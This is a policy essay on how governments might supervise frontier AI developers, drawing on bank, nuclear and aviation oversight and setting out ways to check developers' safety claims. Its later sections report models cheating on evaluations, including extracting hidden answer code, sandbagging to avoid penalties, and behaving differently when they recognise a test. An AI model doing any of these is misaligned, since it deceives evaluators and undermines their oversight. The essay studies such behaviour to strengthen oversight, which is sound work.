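There is a reasonable case for letting the government restrict a model before a law defines the danger, and for keeping its tests secret. If a model can find flaws in common software, attackers with access to it may break into rural hospitals and small banks before they can fix their systems. A legislature could take years to define that danger. The government can lift a restriction after a month, but nobody can undo a release after thousands of customers have used the model. Secrecy also keeps a developer from preparing for the test, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

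Without written criteria, a developer may not know what evidence to gather for officials. It might spend six weeks strengthening its protections against biological misuse when the officials' objection concerned hacking. Competitors and the public can't tell whether officials treated two similar models alike. An administration could also use its discretion to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one, and a court would struggle to tell whether it had.

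Unpublished criteria could also make developers less candid. The federal framework depends on companies volunteering their models and sharing their concerns. A developer that doesn't know which results will delay its launch has a reason to share as few as possible. Restricting one model may then protect the public from it but make it harder to learn about later models.

The danger can justify acting before the rules are ready, but not keeping the procedure secret. A government could keep its test questions classified and still publish which harms concern it, who decides, how long a restriction can last and what kind of evidence would end it. It could give the developer its full reasons for a restriction in private and let a court with security clearance review them. Executive Order 14409 requires none of this, and tells agencies to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

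### How the EU AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests to Euractiv but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

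It is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety, because reports differ. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, sent replies about safety and security. Mätzler's account may partly explain the difference. He writes that developers of models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, received additional questions.

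It is also unclear whether companies had to answer the letters, though any answer had to be truthful either way. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding and says that Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require general-purpose model providers to produce documents. But Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq uses "simple" for requests about certain other AI systems, which a company may decline to answer, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer.

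This power lets the AI Office follow up vague public claims with specific questions that a company can be penalized for answering falsely. For example, a company might say in its system card that it takes intrusions by its models seriously. An official can ask how many have occurred since January, when the company learned of each one, and whether it has searched all its logs. If the company answers two and the true number turns out to be five, the AI Office can compare the two numbers, and the company can't say that the public misunderstood it.

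The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic such questions, according to a November report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission wanted more information about how many safety incidents the companies had recently had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A request like this doesn't imply a violation.

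If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this testing, and a panel of 60 scientists advises it. In November, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell were still urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, the signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Judging by their appeal, the Commission seems to have mostly asked questions in the first four months, which is normal for a new regime but shows little about how it would treat a dishonest answer.

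Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects regulators to issue more orders to correct problems than major penalties in the first year, as happened with earlier EU rules on data protection and cybersecurity. In *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026), he says that an order to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt a company more than a fine. This seems right for a frontier developer, since a few months without European customers may cost it more than a fine of 3% of turnover, and the losses grow until it produces its evidence.

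The Code of Practice also helps officials find out who knew what. Its eighth commitment requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work of managing it, and providing assurance that this work is sound. The developer must describe the assignments in its safety framework and give the people assigned enough staff, money, information and computing power. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, interprets the commitment and offers a checklist. If a report on biological risk proves false, an investigator can begin with the person who owned that risk. Naming that person in advance makes it easier to penalise the managers responsible as well as the company.

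### Overlapping supervisors

A large developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois and sells in Europe will soon answer to four sets of officials. The state laws are modeled on one another, which reduces the burden. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template, and one system card could meet most of the publication duties in all three states. But deadlines for reporting incidents differ, and New York may add requirements.

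The overlap between the three state laws increases the penalties only slightly. If one false sentence in a system card breaks all three laws, and it is the developer's first violation in each state, the combined maximum is $3 million. More usefully, three attorneys general can examine the same claim, so a developer can't rely on one of them being too busy or too friendly to act.

The federal government could override some of these state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump issued an order that sought to take control of AI regulation from the states, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defence contract could therefore keep information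 from California even if Congress never passes an AI law, and the state might have no way to know what was withheld.

California, New York and Illinois each let a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least as strict. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting. In Illinois, it appears to apply to the whole Act, but the federal rules must also include independent audits. Executive Order 14409 would not qualify in any of the three states because it does not require incident reporting.

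Suppose a classified test by the National Security Agency finds that a model is highly skilled at hacking, while the developer's own tests found little. SB 53 lets the developer omit the classified result from its public report, as long as it describes the redaction where security permits. But if the developer writes that it knows of no serious cyber risk, it may mislead the public. It would be safer for the developer to state that it has withheld relevant evidence, and a supervisor should ask about that evidence whenever a report says this.

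The supervisors can't all share what they learn with each other. California's SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to its legislature, governor and agencies, and to the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign regulators. New York may send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include the EU AI Office. A developer could therefore report five intrusions to the EU AI Office and two to California, and neither regulator would necessarily notice the discrepancy.

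In New York, a developer that meets the state's incident rules by reporting under an equivalent federal law must send the state a copy at the same time. Legislators could extend this requirement to everything a developer files on safety with any government, with protection for classified material. This would cost companies little extra because they have already written the documents, and officials could check the filings for contradictions without needing an inspection power.

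## Staff and organise the supervisor

A legal power to inspect test logs is of little use if nobody at the agency can understand them. American regulators of large banks and nuclear plants face a similar problem, and they use dedicated continuous supervision, in which a permanent team follows one bank or plant throughout the year instead of visiting for an annual inspection.

### How bank and nuclear supervisors work

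The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigns a separate team to each of the largest financial companies in its district. In 2014 these teams had 8 to 21 members, with an average of 12 (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017, *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*). About nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, joined each team and answered to both its leader and the head of their own department.

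Team members read the reports that the bank's managers use, some of them daily, and can ask for any others. They meet executives on a schedule and at short notice, and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often put the same question to several people, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. An AI supervisor could do the same with little effort. If a developer's report describes a test as routine, the engineers who ran it may remember it differently.

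When something looks wrong, the team examines it more deeply. It writes down the questions to answer, requests extra data, may check individual transactions, and reports its findings to the bank. In a "horizontal" examination, supervisors compare how several banks handle the same issue. Routine monitoring and other duties took about 60% of staff time in 2014, and deeper work took the rest.

Every year, each team also ranks the main risks at its bank and writes a plan, which it doesn't show the bank. It tries to leave time in the plan for surprises. A committee of senior officials discusses the plans for the largest firms twice a year.

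Supervisors correct most problems in private. Between January 2011 and November 2014, they sent these companies about 1,340 notices of matters requiring attention and 160 of matters requiring immediate attention, but took only about 20 formal actions, such as orders to stop a practice. When banks resolved a matter requiring attention, it took them 1.4 years on average. Frontier models change faster than that, so an AI supervisor should tie the deadline for each correction to the developer's next release.

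The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. They live nearby, respond to events and check the operator's work on site (Hanson, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025). The NRC kept resident inspectors when it revised its inspection programme in 2026, but it is reducing visits by larger regional teams (American Nuclear Society, *NRC adopts ROP updates*, 2026). *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, puts the cut in direct inspection hours at about 40%. More than 1,200 hours a year remain, apparently for each plant.

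Supervisors can follow a firm closely without working inside it. The New York teams used to spend roughly 90% of their time at the banks. This fell to about 55% in 2014 as remote access improved and the Federal Reserve moved staff back to its own offices, partly to protect their independence. An AI supervisor could also do most of its reading remotely, but it should test a model's weights at the developer's premises, because a second copy would give hackers another place to steal them from.

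### A year's plan for one AI developer

The plan below adapts the banking cycle to a developer that releases several models a year.

| How often | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Every week | Reads the register of tests, the list of models in training or internal use, changes to safeguards, and security alerts |
| Every month | Meets the heads of safety, security and product, and puts an unannounced question to several employees |
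| Every quarter | Compares the developer's summary of internal deployment with a sample of raw logs, and updates its own plan |
| Before a major release | Repeats selected tests and tries to get past the safeguards |
| Twice a year | Joins a comparison of one issue across all developers |
| Every year | Ranks the main risks, writes a confidential plan, and asks another team to criticise it |

The test register is the most important weekly record. The developer should enter each test before running it, along with the model version and what would count as a bad result. If someone later deletes an unwelcome score, the team will see a registered test with no result.

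Events that should automatically start a deep examination include a score close to a danger threshold, a change to a test after a bad result, a large gap between the developer's scores and an outsider's, and the sudden departure of a senior safety employee. None of these proves misconduct. An automatic trigger lets officials start an examination without first accusing anyone, and makes it harder for the developer to talk them out of one.

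An average New York team had about 20 people, including specialists. That seems a reasonable starting size for a team supervising an AI developer, though it is only a guess. The team could have a leader and a deputy, six engineers who can run evaluations, three computer-security specialists, two biologists, three people who study internal deployment, two investigators who compare reports with records, and two people who examine management and bonuses. The investigators need not be AI researchers. Someone who has spent ten years finding gaps in company accounts may be better at checking reports against records.

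Suppose each person costs $500,000 a year and each team needs $10 million of computing power. Supervising five developers would then cost $100 million, or $20 million each. That $20 million is about 0.03% of the invented developer's $70 billion turnover.

Developers should pay for the supervisor, as New York's law already requires for its new office. A fixed yearly levy would be better than a fee based on inspectors' hours. Nuclear plant owners pay fees that depend partly on those hours, and the NRC notes that the fees fall when inspectors travel less, which gives owners a financial reason to want fewer inspections. With a fixed levy, the supervisor could also spend the money wherever its concerns were greatest.

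### What Boeing's own staff did not pass on

A government can also save on staff by letting the company's employees check its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft makers to approve designs on its behalf, while the makers still pay them. The FAA relied heavily on this arrangement for Boeing's 737 MAX.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

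Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. The pilots had learned that engineers had extended MCAS to low-speed flight and did not tell the group. The FAA then left MCAS out of its training report, and manuals for American airlines omitted it too. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training.

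The FAA's representatives inside Boeing did not solve this problem. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee said in its final report in September 2020 that some of the representatives knew of the result, and that it had found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure.

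Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each representative. Representatives may speak directly to FAA staff, and companies may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems, and the FAA must review the assumptions behind new critical features before delegating their approval. The FAA had already begun to inspect every new MAX itself before delivery, and it did not let Boeing resume part of that work until September 2025.

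In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. This was a factory error rather than a design fault, so it is little evidence for or against the new certification rules. It did lead the FAA to send more inspectors into the factories.

Employees who run an AI developer's safety tests are in much the same position as Boeing's representatives. A supervisor that relies on them should be able to speak to them privately. It should also require a new filing whenever a system gains abilities or permissions after its tests, because MCAS became more dangerous when Boeing extended a function that the FAA thought it understood.

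### Why Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not act in time

The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had much of the evidence they needed to act. The bank served technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and invested heavily in long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day. In the cover letter to its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and board, but added that its own supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action".

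A long list of findings can make supervision look strict even when the most dangerous problem gets little attention. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. Only one concerned its modelling of interest-rate risk, while more than a dozen concerned information technology and data. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk from 2020 onwards, but raised them only as advice until November 2022.

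The bank also made its risk look smaller. When it exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk in April 2022, it changed an assumption in its model instead of reducing the risk. An AI developer could similarly rescore a test after a bad result.

The delays had several causes:

- Supervisors inherited a good opinion. They had just rated the bank satisfactory when a new team found basic weaknesses in November 2021, and staff wondered whether they could reasonably change the rating so soon.
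- They wanted more proof. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required it.
- They needed agreement. Supervisors in San Francisco usually sought consensus with staff in Washington before changing a rating. Drafting one agreement to make the bank fix its problems took more than seven months, and the bank failed before it received the document.
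- They were short of people. The team grew from about 8 to 20 only after the bank had crossed the size threshold for closer supervision. Across the Federal Reserve, the number of supervision staff fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while banking assets grew by 37%.

The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* reports that even in January 2023, supervisors thought they might raise or lower the bank's liquidity rating, depending on deposits. This evidence is weaker because the Federal Reserve was judging itself and its staff had reason to blame pressure from above. But the dates of the ratings and the unfinished agreement don't depend on anyone's memory.

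An AI supervisor could reduce such delays by deciding in advance what evidence requires action and by when. For example, if a serious finding stays open for 60 days, the case could go automatically to the head of the agency, who would have to restrict the model or record why they chose not to. The supervisor should also begin recruiting a team before a fast-growing developer reaches the legal threshold, because an AI company with enough computing power might outgrow its supervisors in months, rather than the years it took Silicon Valley Bank.

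### Capture through jobs and shared outlook

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. An official who hopes to join a developer at several times the salary may avoid offending it. Others may come to see things as the company does after months of meetings with clever people who answer every question and seem to care about safety.

The evidence on whether regulators favour future employers is mixed. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more American bank regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict. This is more consistent with banks hiring regulators for their knowledge of demanding rules than with banks rewarding leniency. But the study tracked flows of staff, so it can't show whether any particular examiner went easy on a future employer.

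A shared outlook may be harder to deal with, because the official doesn't notice it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described excessive deference to banks and a reluctance among staff to speak up. AI supervisors may be especially prone to adopting the developer's outlook. Many will have studied or worked with its employees, and may already believe, as they do, that a careful company has to stay ahead of careless ones.

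### Remedies and what they cost

Rotation brings in people who haven't formed a view of the firm. The Federal Reserve limits team leaders to five years at one institution, and Eisenbach and colleagues report that leaders at the largest New York firms stayed about 2.3 years on average. For nuclear inspectors, rotation often means moving house. The NRC raised the limit for these inspectors from seven years to ten in September 2025 because it had difficulty filling the posts (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*). It has since extended the ten-year limit to resident inspectors at fuel-cycle facilities, with new guidance on objectivity (NRC 2026).

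Nobody seems to have shown how much objectivity inspectors will lose by staying longer. NRC staff concluded that other safeguards would detect such a loss, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reports. The agency could test this by comparing the findings of long-serving inspectors with those of their replacements at the same plant. Rotating inspectors among AI developers would cost less, because many of the developers have offices in the same few cities. A supervisor could replace a third of each team every year, so that enough people always remember what the developer said about its last model.

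A cooling-off period stops officials from going straight to a company they supervised. American law imposes a one-year period on senior bank examiners. Cooling-off periods remove the most obvious temptation to go easy on a future employer, but there is little direct evidence that they make supervisors stricter, and they could deter the people an AI supervisor most needs. A researcher barred from every frontier developer for two years would lose touch with the field. A ban covering only the developer the researcher had supervised would do less harm, especially if the government paid part of the researcher's salary during the ban.

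Cross-firm reviews make leniency easier to see. Silicon Valley Bank's number of open findings looks alarming mainly because similar banks had a third as many. But in 2022 its supervisors appear to have delayed a stronger warning to wait for a cross-firm review planned for 2023. Officials should therefore never wait for a comparison before acting on a problem they have already found. Cross-firm reviews also take specialists away from the firms they are assigned to, since about half of the New York teams' work involved more than one company.

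A second agency can check the first. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks, and *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses this rotation to compare them. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because both agencies were judging the same banks. However, Silicon Valley Bank failed despite having both a state and a federal supervisor. Two AI agencies would also compete for the same few experts, so the second might do better to re-examine a sample of cases than to build full teams.

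Peer review takes few resources, but its value depends on who does it. Federal Reserve staff in Washington rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" in 2022 and praised the "superior ability" of its Silicon Valley Bank team. The same Washington staff also helped set the bank's ratings, so they were partly reviewing their own judgement. Reviewers of an AI supervision team should come from outside the chain of approval and receive the raw evidence before they read the team's conclusions.

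### Supervising without settled measures of risk

Bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital with its possible losses, and nuclear engineers can estimate how often an accident will damage a reactor's core. No comparable measure exists for the safety of an AI model. A critic could reasonably say that dedicated teams are effective in banking and nuclear power because officials there know what to measure, and that officials supervising AI would have to rely on opinion.

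But the lack of a settled measure is a reason to give supervisors discretion, because fixed rules depend on such a measure even more than discretion does. Settled measures can also mislead. Silicon Valley Bank's funding seemed stable by one standard ratio, although its deposits were concentrated in large uninsured accounts whose owners could withdraw their money at once. Finding that risk required someone to examine who the depositors were.

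The critic is still right that a poor AI supervisor would be harder to identify than a poor bank supervisor. The supervisor can partly remedy this by making its officials record predictions, such as how many hours skilled testers will need to defeat a model's safeguards, and then comparing them with what happens. An official who is always too optimistic about one developer may be incompetent or captured, and should move to another team either way.

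### Who works at the public AI institutes

In 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, hired a director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and senior officials fired him within days, according to the June 2026 essay *What Should Be Done*. Its other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Anthropic's Mythos model, and could not communicate with other agencies. The essay was written by someone who had worked on AI policy in the White House, and carries a note that its views are not OpenAI's. If the account is right, many of the government's specialists were barred from working while it decided whether to restrict new models that summer.

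Higher pay would not have prevented that, but low pay is also a problem. The US government's general pay scale topped out at $195,200 in 2025, while developers advertised safety research jobs at more than $300,000 plus shares. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to about £145,000 for technical posts that year, which is high for the British civil service but far below what its recruits could earn at a developer. The European Commission has said that the AI Office has more than 125 staff, but they include lawyers, economists and administrators, and many do not work on the most capable models.

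Wills suggests that agencies can attract talented people by offering them public service and real decision-making authority. This is plausible only if staff actually get that authority. An engineer may accept half the salary to help decide whether a dangerous model is released, but probably not to join an agency whose staff have been ordered to stop work.

An agency can also recruit from more fields. Hanson suggested letting physical scientists, as well as engineers, apply to become resident nuclear inspectors, without relaxing the training. An AI supervisor could hire bank examiners, accident investigators and software testers for work that depends on comparing records, and save its highest salaries for the few people who can repeat a developer's most difficult tests.

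## Test the evidence behind a safety claim

When a developer tells its supervisor that a model is "below our danger threshold", officials can check the claim in a fixed order. They first state the claim precisely and list what it depends on. Next, they confirm that the developer tested the right model and tested it hard enough, repeat a sample of the tests, read the raw transcripts, and look for unreported runs. Finally, they record what they could not verify.

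### Write the claim precisely

If the danger is hacking, the developer could replace its vague claim with one that officials can test: "The version we released on March 3 completes fewer than 20% of the 200 tasks in this set when its safeguards are off and it has standard hacking tools and ten hours per task." Someone still has to argue that a model scoring under 20% can't do serious damage, but that argument is separate from the test result.

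Even a careful developer can leave a claim vague. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of it by six outsiders. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers wrote their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The safety case covered "internal deployment" but left unclear whether this meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also left unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, and what would make the conclusion expire.

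The reviewers thought the safety case was more explicit than most. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. A supervisor should establish a safety case's purpose at the start, because otherwise the developer can later call a weak one exploratory.

### List what the claim rests on

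Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Declare and Justify* that regulation require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. The hacking claim rests on at least four assumptions: the 200 tasks resemble real attacks, the testers gave the model suitable tools, real attackers won't run it for much longer than ten hours, and the model performed as well as it could.

Officials can then look for counterexamples to each assumption. Google DeepMind had assumed that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in August 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases ordinary checks let a single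 change through, so no stealth was needed. The accidents show that severe harm can happen before anyone has time to notice, though not that a scheming model would succeed in causing it.

This review took about four person-months, and the reviewers had little contact with the developer. A supervisor can't spend that long on every sentence in a system card, so it should concentrate on claims that would change a decision if they were false.

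### Check the model and the effort behind the test

Officials can confirm the model's version with a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the weights. Changing even one weight changes the code. If the developer records the fingerprint with every test, officials can compare it with the fingerprint of the model customers are using. An exchange like the one over Google's Deep Think update would then take minutes.

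The fingerprint doesn't cover everything that affects how a model performs. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI testing bodies, warns that the same model can perform differently depending on who runs it and with what settings. For example, a company may compress a model to save computing power. Officials should therefore also ask the tested model and the public one the same questions, and investigate any large difference.

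Weak elicitation is harder to spot than a wrong version, because the developer may have followed its plan exactly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of the many reasons test scores can be too low. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures. Adding a missing tool often raised scores by over 10%. A scoring bug led testers to underestimate one Anthropic model by 16%. Some tests also count a refusal as a failure, although a model that refuses to write an attack may be able to write it.

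A model's score also depends on the time or computing budget it is given. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that hacking agents improve by roughly the same amount each time testers multiply the amount of text the model may produce by a given factor. Officials should therefore ask for the score at several budgets. If it rises from 6% to 8% to 10% with each tenfold increase and is still rising at the largest budget, the developer has not found the model's limit. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also points out that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

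Testers improve a score by trying different instructions and settings, and NAAIMES advises them to do this on different tasks from the ones they report. If they tune on the reported tasks, they may find settings that suit those tasks in particular and overstate the model's ability. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. For a claim that a model is *not* dangerous, overstating ability is the safer error, so a supervisor should worry more about a developer that did no tuning at all.

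### Repeat tests and read the transcripts

Suppose the developer reports 20 successes on the 200 hacking tasks, or 10%. If officials pick 50 of the tasks at random and run them again, they should see about five successes. Ten or more would happen by luck only about one time in 40, so that result would justify repeating the whole test. A smaller difference may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

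Officials must choose the test tasks themselves, preferably including some the developer has never seen. If the model scores 10% on the developer's tasks and 30% on similar new ones, the developer may have trained it to refuse or fail the familiar ones, or the new tasks may simply be easier. Testing an older model on both sets would help show which explanation is right.

Transcripts record what the model did at each step, so they can show that it passed a test by finding the answer online or failed because a program crashed. A score alone can't distinguish these cases from real ability or a real lack of it. Kirgis and colleagues also found that faulty and ambiguous tasks in a customer-service test caused it to understate by nearly 50% how consistently leading agents succeeded.

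Nobody can read every line of a transcript when an agent takes thousands of steps. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, by the US agency CAISI, describes how the agency uses AI tools to help find cheating in its own tests. NAAIMES recommends checking such tools against human readers on a sample of transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written with researchers from the UK and US government institutes, offers a procedure officials could adopt. For the hacking claim, officials should begin with the runs in which the model failed, because a failure caused by a faulty test makes the model look safer than it is.

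### Look for runs that nobody reported

A developer that publishes only the best of several runs can easily report a pass for a model that usually fails. If a model passes a safety test only 30% of the time, the chance that it fails five runs in a row is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so it has about an 83% chance of passing at least once.

The test register can prevent this if each entry also states the number of runs and the scoring method, and if the developer logs every run. NAAIMES describes registering plans in advance as good practice and recommends that testers label each log by purpose, so that outsiders can tell a trial run from a final one. Without the labels, a developer could claim that any bad result came from a trial run.

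Officials can compare the register with records of computing use. If one run of a biology test takes 40 hours on a certain machine, and the register lists three runs, the testing team should have used about 120 hours. A total of 200 hours would be enough for two unlisted runs. Any such runs may have been honest attempts to fix a fault, but the developer should be able to produce their logs.

The supervisor has to follow the same rule. If officials run 20 different tests on a safe model, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 64%. Officials who publish only the alarm would mislead the public as badly as a developer that publishes only the test its model passed.

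### Work out how much a clean record proves

Some claims are about how often a model does something harmful. The calculation for a decade without biological attacks also works for test runs. If testers see no failures in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A model that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean runs needed |
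|---|---|
| Below 10% | About 30 |
| Below 1% | About 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

Testers who see one failure need about 475 runs in total, instead of the 300 needed with no failures, to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. They must choose the larger number before they start, or they could keep running tests until the results look good.

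Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. A model that handles 10 million requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day at that rate. This might be tolerable for rude answers but not for instructions that help someone make a pathogen.

The runs also have to be independent. Testers who ask 30 questions ten times each have 300 runs, but if the model nearly always responds the same way to the same question, they learn little more than they would from 30 runs and can support only a claim of "below 10%".

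Making the runs representative is harder. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses models that behave badly only under conditions that are rare in tests but common in use. Testers who see only the model's answers can't reliably estimate the danger if they expect those conditions to come up about once or less in the whole test. For example, if a condition arises in one of every 10,000 test questions, 3,000 runs have a 74% chance of missing it. A clean record would not protect customers who meet that condition every day. The formula 3/*n* therefore applies only to conditions like those in the test, and a safety report should describe those conditions next to the number.

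### METR's three estimates for one model

An honest scoring choice can also move a result across a threshold. METR, a nonprofit, times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In one case it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

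| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work, but it might have done the work if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving out the attempts where it cheated avoids that problem but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

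If a law set a danger threshold at 40 hours, the developer could report 11.3 hours and stay below it, while a critic could report 71 and declare a breach, without either of them inventing a figure. A regulator should therefore fix the scoring rule before anyone sees the results, and require developers to report the results under alternative rules too. The right rule depends on the claim being tested. There is good reason to count cheating as failure when measuring whether a model can do ordinary software work, but much less reason when measuring hacking ability, because finding a flaw in a test environment is a form of hacking.

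METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not much beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own figures, so a supervisor would want to repeat some of those tests.

Errors in analysis can also matter. In a March post, METR (2026) explained that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A developer that finds such a mistake should recalculate its old results, whether they rise or fall.

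### When the model recognises the test

The statistics assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. But a model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in use or deliberately do worse at a dangerous skill. Kirgis and colleagues cite written reasoning by OpenAI's o3 in which it planned to answer physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

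Developers often measure a model's awareness of being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about it. UK AISI's comparison of two Anthropic models, described in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), shows why this can mislead. When testers asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. Yet the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A reader who saw only the rate of unprompted mentions would think the problem had nearly gone away.

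Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six models whose weights are public. The researchers could partly distinguish test questions from ordinary ones using the models' internal activity, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it had noticed. The two kinds of question came from different collections, so the differences in internal activity may partly reflect the questions' style. They also report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because it too often mentioned being tested.

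A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link between recognising a test and changing behaviour in openly available models, although it studied behaviour changes in depth in just one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, is also more optimistic about what tests can show. He told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. In the same article, however, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching.

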